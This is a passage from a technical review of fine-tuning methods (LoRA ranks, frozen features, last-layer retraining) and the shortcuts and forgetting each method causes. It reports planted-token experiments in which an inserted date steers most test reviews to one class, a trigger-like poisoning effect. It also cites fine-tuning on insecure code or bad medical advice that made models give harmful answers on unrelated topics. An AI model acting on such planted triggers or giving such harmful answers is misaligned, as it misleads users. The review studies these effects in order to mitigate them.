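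A gentler fine-tuning run would explain both differences. Trivedi and colleagues trained for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Kumar and colleagues tried six rates and kept the one with the best ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues' finding that effective robustness peaks and then fades during fine-tuning also supports this explanation. But Trivedi and colleagues' run still changed the features considerably, reducing their similarity to the pretrained features to 0.68, compared with 0.79 for probing then fine-tuning. A small change in the features therefore cannot fully explain the differences.

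Trivedi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 needs more change to the features than the other two datasets, whereas Living-17 is a subset of the ImageNet data used in pretraining. That could explain why full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on Living-17, but not why another team got the opposite result on STL with the same kind of network. The teams may also have cropped, altered or resized the images differently. Running both recipes at the same learning rates would show how much the rate matters.

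### Shortcuts in frozen features

The domino result therefore does not resolve the objection to step 4 raised by the cow example. In a test closer to that case, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*) trained a new last layer on frozen ImageNet features to sort ordinary photographs into nine broad classes. The layer scored 92% with objects on a black background and 86% with objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, so freezing the features had not stopped it from using the background.

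*SpurLens* (2025) reports a similar effect in the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that takes images and text. Linear classifiers on the encoder's features missed objects more often when the cues that usually accompany them were absent, though the size of the effect varied greatly by class.

Full fine-tuning may also leave a pretrained shortcut in place. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sub-layer) in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Before the model had trained on any X-rays, the head responded to corner annotations in 61.5% of a set of chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning, the figure was 62.5%, and 121 of the original 123 images still showed the behaviour, which freezing would also have preserved.

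A linear head also has a simplicity bias of its own, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, a cow's shape gives a feature equal to y, and the background gives a feature equal to 5y. A head with weights w₁ and w₂ fits these data when

w₁ + 5w₂ = 1.

Ordinary training favours the smallest weights that fit, which are w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26. The background then supplies 25/26 of the answer, about 96%, because its feature is larger. If a cow appears on the wrong background, the output is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, so the head gets the answer wrong.

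In general, the head's penalty for using a direction k in the features is v_k²/λ_k, where v_k is how strongly the head uses that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, and λ_k is its original variance. The penalty is therefore smaller for directions with more variance. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. Whitening needs some training images in which the shortcut fails, because it cannot separate two perfectly correlated features.

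On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. Whitening doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. It gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and negation words are the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature, and may be partly needed for the task. They had first fine-tuned the networks on the same biased data, so their results concern which features a head uses and don't test whether features untouched by fine-tuning are safer.

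### Retraining the head on balanced data

If the head uses the wrong features, retraining it on better data might be enough. In a method they called deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues fully fine-tuned pretrained networks on biased data, froze them, and trained a new last layer on a small set in which every group was equally common. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training birds appear against the expected background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.

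| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water bird | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | relation between sentences | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

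Retraining only the head improved accuracy on the worst group in all four datasets. The largest gain was on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men make up 1% of the training images. Average accuracy fell, as one would expect, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data and the shortcut works for the common groups.

After full fine-tuning on images whose background always matched the bird, the network scored 38.4% on its worst group. Its accuracy rose to 94% when the experimenters replaced the background with plain grey. Full fine-tuning had changed the features without removing what the network needed to recognise birds, which goes against the usual reading of step 3.

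Fully fine-tuning the network on the biased data worked better than keeping its original features. With untouched ImageNet features, a head trained on balanced data scored 88.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 73.1% in CelebA. The same kind of head scored 92.9% and 88.3% after full fine-tuning. For these shortcuts, preserving the pretrained features was unnecessary, and the balance of the head's training data mattered more.

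Restricting the retraining stage to the head still helped. Fully fine-tuning the pretrained network on only the small balanced set gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, both below the scores from retraining the head. The balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, so a network with millions of free parameters can easily overfit it.

Even with balanced data, retraining the head did not always work. Kirichenko and colleagues built their own two-class dominoes and trained networks on them from random weights. When the digit matched the photograph 99% of the time or less, a new head could recover the right answer from the features almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the other half was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. So a perfectly reliable shortcut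 can keep a network from learning a much harder feature well.

### Later tests of last-layer retraining

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of groups at both stages of training while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the head gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Retraining had earlier seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, which would suggest that the restriction itself was the remedy. They traced most of those earlier gains to methods that had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first model got wrong.

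A balanced set may not be enough for messier data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the part of the network where shortcuts do their damage. In one dataset, they placed an MNIST digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. They divided networks pretrained on ImageNet into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on images with a misleading digit and the others on images where the digit carried no information. If one block were responsible, training only that block on the images with a misleading digit would cause all the extra errors on clean data.

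No single block was responsible for the shortcut learning. The early layers mostly made the shortcut easier for later layers to use, while the later layers mostly lost features that predict the label without it. This loss suggests that the conclusion from Waterbirds, that biased fine-tuning leaves the useful features almost intact, doesn't always hold. Freezing layers could help preserve those features, but the layers that mattered most varied with the dataset and architecture, so Tsoy and Konstantinov advise against a general rule about which ones to freeze.

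## A planted token in the training text

A developer can choose how large a module to train, as well as which layers to freeze. Two lines of research lead to opposite predictions about how module size affects reliance on shortcuts. A small module should be safer if large models use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions, but more at risk if small models learn the shortcut and little else. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) varied the rank of LoRA modules and planted tokens, such as dates, in the training texts of one class. Their results fit each prediction under different conditions, but they trained many of the models only briefly.

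### Memorising the exceptions

The case for small models comes from a 2020 paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained classifiers of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the training images so that every combination of label and shortcut counted equally.

On CelebA, average error fell as the network grew, but error on the worst group rose. The narrowest network mislabelled 25.6% of that group, while networks wide enough to fit every training image mislabelled more than 60%. For Waterbirds, the researchers froze a pretrained network and varied only the size of the classifier on top. Size still mattered with the features frozen, as the best small classifier mislabelled 26.6% of the worst group, compared with at least 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image.

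They explain this with a simulation of 3,000 training examples. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of them, leaving 300 exceptions. The genuine features were much noisier, and their noise levels imply that even the best rule based on them would get about 16% of examples wrong. A model that fits every training example must therefore memorise about 480 examples if it uses the genuine features, but only 300 if it uses the shortcut. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, and training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, so a large model uses the shortcut. A small model cannot memorise, and because the exceptions count for more in training, it does better with the genuine features.

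In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, or made all the groups equally common, large models did best.

The advantage of small models depends on giving the rare groups extra weight. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also describes the result as applying to reweighted training, and proves that relying on a shortcut can lower the error on in-distribution data. Most people who fine-tune a model do not reweight, because they do not know which examples belong to the rare groups.

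Balancing the data worked better than shrinking the model. Sagawa and colleagues discarded CelebA images until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images mislabelled 15.1% of the worst group, about ten percentage points less than the narrowest network trained on the full dataset. The two networks had almost the same average error.

### Small models and easy cues

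Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, found that a small language model relied on shortcuts more than a large one. They fine-tuned TinyBERT (4 million parameters) and BERT-base (110 million) on MultiNLI. TinyBERT scored 67% on ordinary test pairs and BERT-base 84.5%. They then tested both models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. On pairs where this overlap was misleading because the second sentence did not follow from the first, TinyBERT got 0.4% right and BERT-base 26.7%.

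They also sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that one sentence followed from the other, and the two shared at least five words. Both cues were already known shortcuts in this dataset.

In a controlled test, a digit before the second sentence gave away the label in a chosen share of 20,000 training pairs. TinyBERT came to depend mainly on the digit. When the digit was right in 90% of the training pairs, TinyBERT's accuracy on test pairs with random digits was 0%. That figure is hard to explain, since a model that always followed a random digit would be right about a third of the time.

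Small networks also pick up planted shortcuts in images. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) uses a small network to find CIFAR-10 images that probably contain a shortcut, so that those images count less when training a larger network.

TinyBERT is small throughout, so its pretrained features are also weaker than BERT-base's. A small module on a large frozen model can use all of the large model's features, so it may behave quite differently. Changing the rank of a LoRA module tests this more directly, because the pretrained model stays the same.

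### A date in the reviews

Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters with LoRA modules of rank 1, 16, 32 and 64. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), financial statements (three classes), CommonSenseQA (five possible answers) and Bias in Bios, which contains short biographies (28 occupations). The researchers added dates, country names or HTML tags to a share of the training texts in one class. Each of these texts got either a single token or enough tokens to equal 10% of its length.

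Researchers planted a single token, a date, in every training text of one class, trained a model at rank 64, and then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned about 98% of the reviews to the class whose training texts had contained dates, whereas the base model had split them 56% to 44%. Pretraining could not have taught the model that a date means a good review, so this result, like the arbitrary rules that Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter learned, is evidence against step 4.

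To compare ranks, they tested each model on the same texts with and without the planted tokens, then subtracted the accuracy without the tokens from the accuracy with them, in percentage points. As in training, they planted tokens in only one class, so the tokens indicate the correct class. The results below are for arctic-embed-l, a 335-million-parameter model, on IMDB, with tokens in half of the texts in one class.

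| Tokens planted in each text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of the text | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the text | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of the text | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

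The gap grew with rank when the planted token was a single country name or HTML tag. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a low rank acts as a regulariser here by limiting memorisation. When the token was a single date, the gap shrank slightly as rank increased, although it grew in their smallest model, arctic-embed-xs.

When planted tokens made up 10% of the text, the gap shrank as rank increased for all three kinds of token. For arctic-embed-xs on IMDB, it fell from 20.14 points at rank 1 to 6.97 at rank 64. Mateos Salles and colleagues argue that a larger module has enough capacity to learn both the meaningful features and the planted ones. All six models they tested on IMDB had a smaller gap at rank 64 than at rank 1, but for Llama-3-8B the difference was only 0.1 points. The pattern was much weaker on the other three datasets, where the gap was larger at rank 64 than at rank 1 in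 7 of 15 comparisons.

### What the gap measures

The tokens can change the model's answers only on the texts that contain them. Mateos Salles and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class. If there are K classes and a share s of one class gets tokens, the gap is

G = (s/K)(h − r),

where h is the accuracy on those texts with the tokens and r is the accuracy on the same texts without them. Since h cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible gap is s/K. With tokens in half of one class, that is 25 points on IMDB, 10 on CommonSenseQA and 1.8 on Bias in Bios.

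Although small, the gap of 0.85 points on Bias in Bios is almost half of the maximum. On CommonSenseQA, gaps for the smaller models were mostly between 9 and 10 points, so these models recognised hardly any of the texts in that class without the tokens, having learned almost nothing about the task beyond the shortcut.

The 20.14-point gap on IMDB means that h and r differed by about 81 points, so without the tokens the rank-1 model recognised at most 19% of the reviews in that class. Guessing would get half of them right. At rank 64, the gap is consistent with an accuracy of up to 72%.

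A large gap may therefore mean that a model is bad at the task, and a model with a small gap may still rely on the token. A model that labels every clean review correctly has a gap of zero, even if adding a date to a negative review would make it answer "positive". Measuring how far a token can override the text at each rank would require planting tokens in the other class too.

### Training for longer

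The small models trained for 500 steps. With 16 texts per step on a single processor, that is 8,000 reviews, or about a third of the IMDB training set. Mateos Salles and colleagues also trained arctic-embed-xs for longer, again with tokens making up 10% of the text.

| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 1 minus rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 | 13.2 |
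| 5,000 | 6.95 | 5.07 | 4.72 | 4.26 | 2.7 |
| 30,000 | 5.27 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.34 | 0.9 |

The difference between ranks 1 and 64 fell from 13.2 points to 0.9. Most of the advantage of higher rank was apparently faster learning, since the rank-1 module took longer to learn the task but eventually did nearly as well. Mateos Salles and colleagues correctly point out that higher rank still helped, but the remaining difference is small.

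Slow learning may not explain the whole gap. The larger models were trained until their performance stopped improving, and one of them, OpenELM-3B, still had a gap of 8.64 points at rank 1 and 1.19 points at rank 64.

Short training could also explain why a single token had less effect at low rank. After 500 steps, a rank-1 module may not have learned to use one country name in a long review, although it has learned to use a cue that takes up a tenth of the text. If so, the low-rank models' small gaps would grow with further training, and low rank would only have delayed learning the shortcut. This is untested, because the longer runs did not include a single-token version.

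A larger pretrained model was not necessarily safer. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps when dates made up 10% of the text. Without the dates, it recognised at most about half of the reviews in that class, by the formula above. Film reviews should be easy for a model of this size, so the training may have gone wrong.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Comparing ranks does not show whether LoRA is more vulnerable than full fine-tuning. In an appendix, Mateos Salles and colleagues report gaps for five fully fine-tuned models on IMDB. The table compares these with the LoRA results with tokens making up 10% of the text.

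| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-xs (22 million parameters) | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| arctic-embed-l (335 million) | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM-3B | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

They do not state how many tokens they planted in the full fine-tuning runs, so the columns may not be comparable. If the conditions were the same, full fine-tuning did about as well as rank 64 on the three smaller models and much worse on the two with 3 billion parameters. That would be evidence for restricting larger models and against using very low ranks in small ones. But full fine-tuning is sensitive to the learning rate, and a badly trained model would also have a large gap.

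The paper's title is a warning to LoRA users in particular, but the appendix shows the same weakness in full fine-tuning. The experiments do establish that a small module on a frozen model can learn a planted shortcut very easily.

### Few features or small weights

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) compares two penalties for linear models, and the choice between them resembles the choice between limiting an update's rank and limiting its size. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to keep only a few features. An L2 penalty adds up their squares and keeps all the weights small.

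When a genuine feature and a shortcut always agree in the training data, an L1 penalty is the same whichever one the model keeps, so the model may keep only the shortcut. An L2 penalty divides the weight equally between them. Hong and colleagues conclude that L1 can increase reliance on a shortcut, while L2 reduces it but may also suppress the genuine features.

The claim about L2 does not hold in general. Suppose the label equals the genuine feature, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both features have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the model gives the genuine feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.5, the weights become 0.48 and 0.31. The penalty moves weight onto the shortcut because splitting weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squared weights.

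### Supplying the shortcut during training

Another approach is to supply the shortcut during training so that the model does not need to learn it. Sanh and colleagues did this with two language models, TinyBERT and BERT-base. They trained TinyBERT on the task and froze it, then added its score for each label to BERT-base's and trained BERT-base to make the combined scores right. BERT-base learns little from examples that TinyBERT already gets right with confidence. When TinyBERT is confidently wrong, BERT-base has to outweigh its scores, which it cannot do using the same shortcut.

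Used without TinyBERT, BERT-base scored 56.4% on the HANS pairs with misleading overlap, up from 26.7% with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI, and from 98.1% to 81.1% on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. The method depends on a helper that learns little besides the shortcut. With a helper about ten times larger, BERT-base got 97% of the misleading pairs right but only 28% of MultiNLI.

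Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to image generation in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*. Their adapter takes a photograph of a person and steers FLUX, a frozen text-to-image model, to produce new pictures of the same person. In the usual training, the system has to reproduce the photograph it was given. Copying the pose and expression helps with that, so the adapter learns to copy them along with the face, even though the image generator is frozen. It later copies them even when the prompt asks for different ones.

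To prevent this, they trained the adapter A by minimising

L(G(A(X), S(C)), X),

where X is the photograph, G is the image generator, L measures the error in the reproduction, and S is a frozen helper module that supplies the unwanted attributes C. After training, they removed S. One version of S was a ControlNet, an existing kind of module that guides the generator with a map of the person's pose and expression. Another was a LoRA module that they had trained on the same photographs to absorb their general style.

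| Training method | Identity (higher is better) | Expression (higher is better) | Head pose error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter training | 0.715 | 0.347 | 16.1 |
| With the LoRA helper | 0.671 | 0.458 | 13.3 |
| With the ControlNet helper | 0.712 | 0.580 | 12.7 |

With the ControlNet helper, the generated pictures followed the prompt's expression and head pose much better, and the face stayed about as recognisable. The LoRA helper improved the results less and lowered the identity score, perhaps because a module trained on the same photographs had learned some of what distinguishes one face from another. The ControlNet helper requires the developer to know what the shortcut is and to have a module that can supply it.

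### Removing the shortcut from the gradient

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find the shortcut without knowing in advance what it is. They assume the shortcut pushes the model in the same direction in every training example, while a varied task pushes it in many directions. If so, the strongest direction in a LoRA update should correspond to the shortcut.

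Their method, GRASP, trains a LoRA module in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction in each matrix's update. This direction consists of a vector v, for the inputs the update responds to, and a vector u, for the outputs it produces. The method then discards the module and trains a new one from scratch. At every step, it removes the part of the gradient g that lies along this direction:

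g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The pretrained weights keep any component they already had along this direction, but fine-tuning can now add almost nothing to it.

For a large dataset, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the direction they find and the true shortcut is at least

1 − 2M/(a√r),

where 1 is a perfect match, M is the size of the task's average gradient, a is the size of the shortcut's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut's gradient is five times as large as the task's and the task uses 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If it is only half as large, the formula gives 0 and guarantees nothing.

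The GRASP experiments used three datasets that had each caused an unwanted side effect in training. Training on insecure code or bad medical advice had made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and training on mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit had shifted a model's political answers to the right.

| Training data | Side effect | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
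|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | harmful answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | harmful answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Reddit financial posts | right-leaning answers | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The figures for harmful answers leave out incoherent responses. Before any fine-tuning, 33.6% of the third model's political answers leaned right, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. The financial advice was also better with GRASP than with ordinary LoRA, but training on the posts with either method made it worse than the original model's, which had scored 1.69.

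Blocking a direction can fail if training produces the same behaviour in another way. On the insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also blocked a direction they had found from labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers. Harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but were back at 3.3% after two. With GRASP, they stayed at zero after two and three passes.

GRASP might not work on the planted tokens, because telling positive reviews from negative ones may also depend mainly on a single direction. The strongest part of the update could then encode the task rather than the date. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets with varied tasks for this reason, and recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

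## Low-rank and full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

The planted-token experiments tested models only on the new task. Biderman and colleagues also tested the abilities models had before fine-tuning when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. On programming questions, LoRA at a high rank learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. When training ran to billions of tokens, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank they tried.

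### Measuring learning and forgetting

Every model started from Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, and was trained on programming or mathematics in one of two ways. Instruction tuning used up to 16 passes through a set of question-answer pairs, about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages.

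The LoRA modules had ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and covered every attention and feed-forward matrix. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. In instruction tuning, LoRA did best at learning rates about ten times higher than those best for full fine-tuning, and it was more sensitive to the learning rate.

They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school word problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge). Guessing would give a retention score of about 0.33, and the models that had changed least scored about 0.65.

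A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would score well on retention, so Biderman and colleagues plotted a curve of learning against retention for each method, with a point for each length of training. After four passes through the programming questions, for example, the rank-16 model had the best retention, 0.652, but it solved only 35.8% of HumanEval, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning.

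### The trade-off in numbers

The table gives some points from these curves. Learning is measured as the share of problems solved, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training data | Method | Length of training | Learning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Code instructions | Full fine-tuning | 4 passes | 0.470 | 0.512 |
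| Code instructions | Full fine-tuning | 8 passes | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Maths instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 0.625 | 0.599 |
| Maths instructions | Full fine-tuning | 2 passes | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Raw code | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| Raw code | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Raw code | Full fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 0.263 | 0.545 |
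| Raw maths | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Raw maths | Full fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 0.293 | 0.618 |

The best evidence for LoRA comes from fine-tuning on code instructions. At nearly the same HumanEval score, retention was 0.185 higher with rank-256 LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After 16 passes over the data, retention was about 0.51 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. By then, full fine-tuning had erased roughly three quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing.

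Part of that gap may come from the learning rate. The search selected rates for full fine-tuning based on how well the model learned the new task, which gave 0.00005 on code and 0.00001 on mathematics. A lower rate on code might have led to much less forgetting with only slightly less learning.

On the mathematics instructions, the two methods were close. At a retention of 0.599, full fine-tuning solved 1.6 percentage points more of GSM8K than LoRA, or about 21 questions. With less training, LoRA was slightly ahead. It scored 0.607 for both learning and retention after two passes at rank 256, while full fine-tuning scored 0.604 and 0.598 after one pass. After 16 passes, retention was 0.567 for LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

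With raw code, full fine-tuning learned more than the low-rank modules at every length of training. The rank-256 module needed 20 billion tokens to match what full fine-tuning had reached with 4 billion, though it had forgotten slightly less at that point. With raw mathematics, the methods performed about equally at first, but full fine-tuning did better from 4 billion tokens onwards. The rank-16 module solved 15.8% of GSM8K at the end of training, only slightly more than the original model's 14.5%.

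On raw mathematics, full fine-tuning could change every parameter and learned far more than LoRA, yet it retained just as much of the model's earlier ability. This fits poorly with the idea that being able to change more of a model makes it forget more. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, so they resemble the pretraining data. How much a model forgets seems to depend on how unfamiliar the new data are, as well as on how much of the model can change.

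Most people fine-tune on a mixture of conversations, questions and code, not on a single subject. On one such mixture, Tülu-v2-mix, all the methods forgot little. After two passes, full fine-tuning had the highest retention, at 0.660, while the LoRA models scored between 0.649 and 0.653. By six passes the LoRA models had higher retention, but full fine-tuning had reached its best performance by the second pass, so someone who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer LoRA for retention.

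### Other regularisers and the variety of answers

LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than two standard regularisers, weight decay and attention dropout. Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and attention dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training. Biderman and colleagues tried two strengths of each on the code instructions. With either one, the models learned and forgot about as much as with full fine-tuning alone, except that weight decay made them worse in the longest runs. Models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot much less.

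Neither alternative was designed to keep a model close to its pretrained parameters. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so a penalty on the distance from those values would have been a closer comparison.

LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. For each HumanEval problem, the experimenters generated 50 programs and counted how many were different. The original model produced the most different programs, full fine-tuning produced the fewest, and LoRA was in between, for both correct and incorrect answers. The measure is crude, since two programs count as different even if they differ only by a space.

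More variety should help when a user can generate many programs and keep any that works. The researchers tested this by making the models' choices more random and allowing up to 256 attempts per problem. The fully fine-tuned model did better with few attempts. The rank-256 model, whose programs were more varied, narrowed the gap as attempts increased but did not overtake the fully fine-tuned model.

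### How large a rank the task needs

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the guess that the change a task requires has a low rank. Biderman and colleagues checked this by looking at the change Δ that full fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix during training on raw code. Any matrix can be broken into a sum of simple pieces,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each piece responds to one input direction v and pushes the output along one direction u, with a strength σ. This is the singular value decomposition. If Δ had a low rank, a few pieces would account for nearly all of it.

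The number of pieces needed to account for 90% of the variation in Δ was 10 to 100 times what the usual LoRA ranks provide, even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens. This number grew with further training and was larger in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. For one 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, it was more than 1,500.

This does not prove that learning to program requires a high-rank update. Adding small random numbers to every entry of a matrix also creates a high-rank change, and full fine-tuning may add a lot of this noise. Biderman and colleagues accept that a low-rank solution could exist even if full fine-tuning does not find it. They did not repeat the analysis for instruction tuning, where rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

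*LoRA Without Regret*, a later study published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning when it is applied to all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has enough capacity for the information in the training data. The researchers tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate for each setup.

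A rank-256 LoRA module on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 module on the feed-forward matrices, though each had about 250 million parameters. In some cases, large batches (many examples processed before each update) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

A rough calculation applies the capacity condition to the earlier results. Thinking Machines estimate that typical training text contains at most about one bit of information per token, and cite work in which networks stored two bits per parameter. A rank-256 module on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. That is far more than the 73 million tokens of programming instructions would need, and far less than 20 billion tokens of raw code would need. By the same calculation, a rank-16 module could hold about 88 million bits, which should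 just suffice for the instructions, yet rank 16 fell well short of full fine-tuning on them. The estimate is therefore useful only when a module's capacity is much larger or smaller than the data requires.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, provides much less information. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gave at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 module with about 3 million parameters did as well as full fine-tuning.

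Thinking Machines measured prediction error and reward but not forgetting, so their results show when LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, but not whether it still forgets less in those cases. Tastan's *LoFT* narrows the remaining gap in learning by making LoRA's optimiser approximate the updates that full fine-tuning would make. The closer the approximation, the less reason there is to expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning.

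### New directions in the weights

Models can score the same on a task even when fine-tuning has changed them in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. They used the Llama-2-7B models from the code and mathematics experiments, and their own fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base.

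Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the matrix's existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the pretrained directions, a direction y in the tuned matrix is an intruder when

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, and ε is a threshold the experimenter chooses. It may seem impossible for a direction to be unlike all the others when the others already span the whole space. But in a space of n dimensions, the largest cosine can be as low as 1/√n. For n = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

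Intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 module trained on mathematics had none. Low rank concentrates the update in a few directions, and multiplying two trained matrices further amplifies the strongest of them. Freezing one of the two matrices and training only the other produced far fewer intruders.

With commonly used settings, LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning. On six classification tasks, RoBERTa reached about the same accuracy with either method, but the LoRA models remained better at predicting words in text like their pretraining data. This rules out the simplest explanation, that LoRA forgets less only because it learns less.

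LoRA's advantage disappeared with other settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA modules on MultiNLI at several learning rates. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning while reaching similar accuracy. The number of intruder dimensions correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training, using

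W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ,

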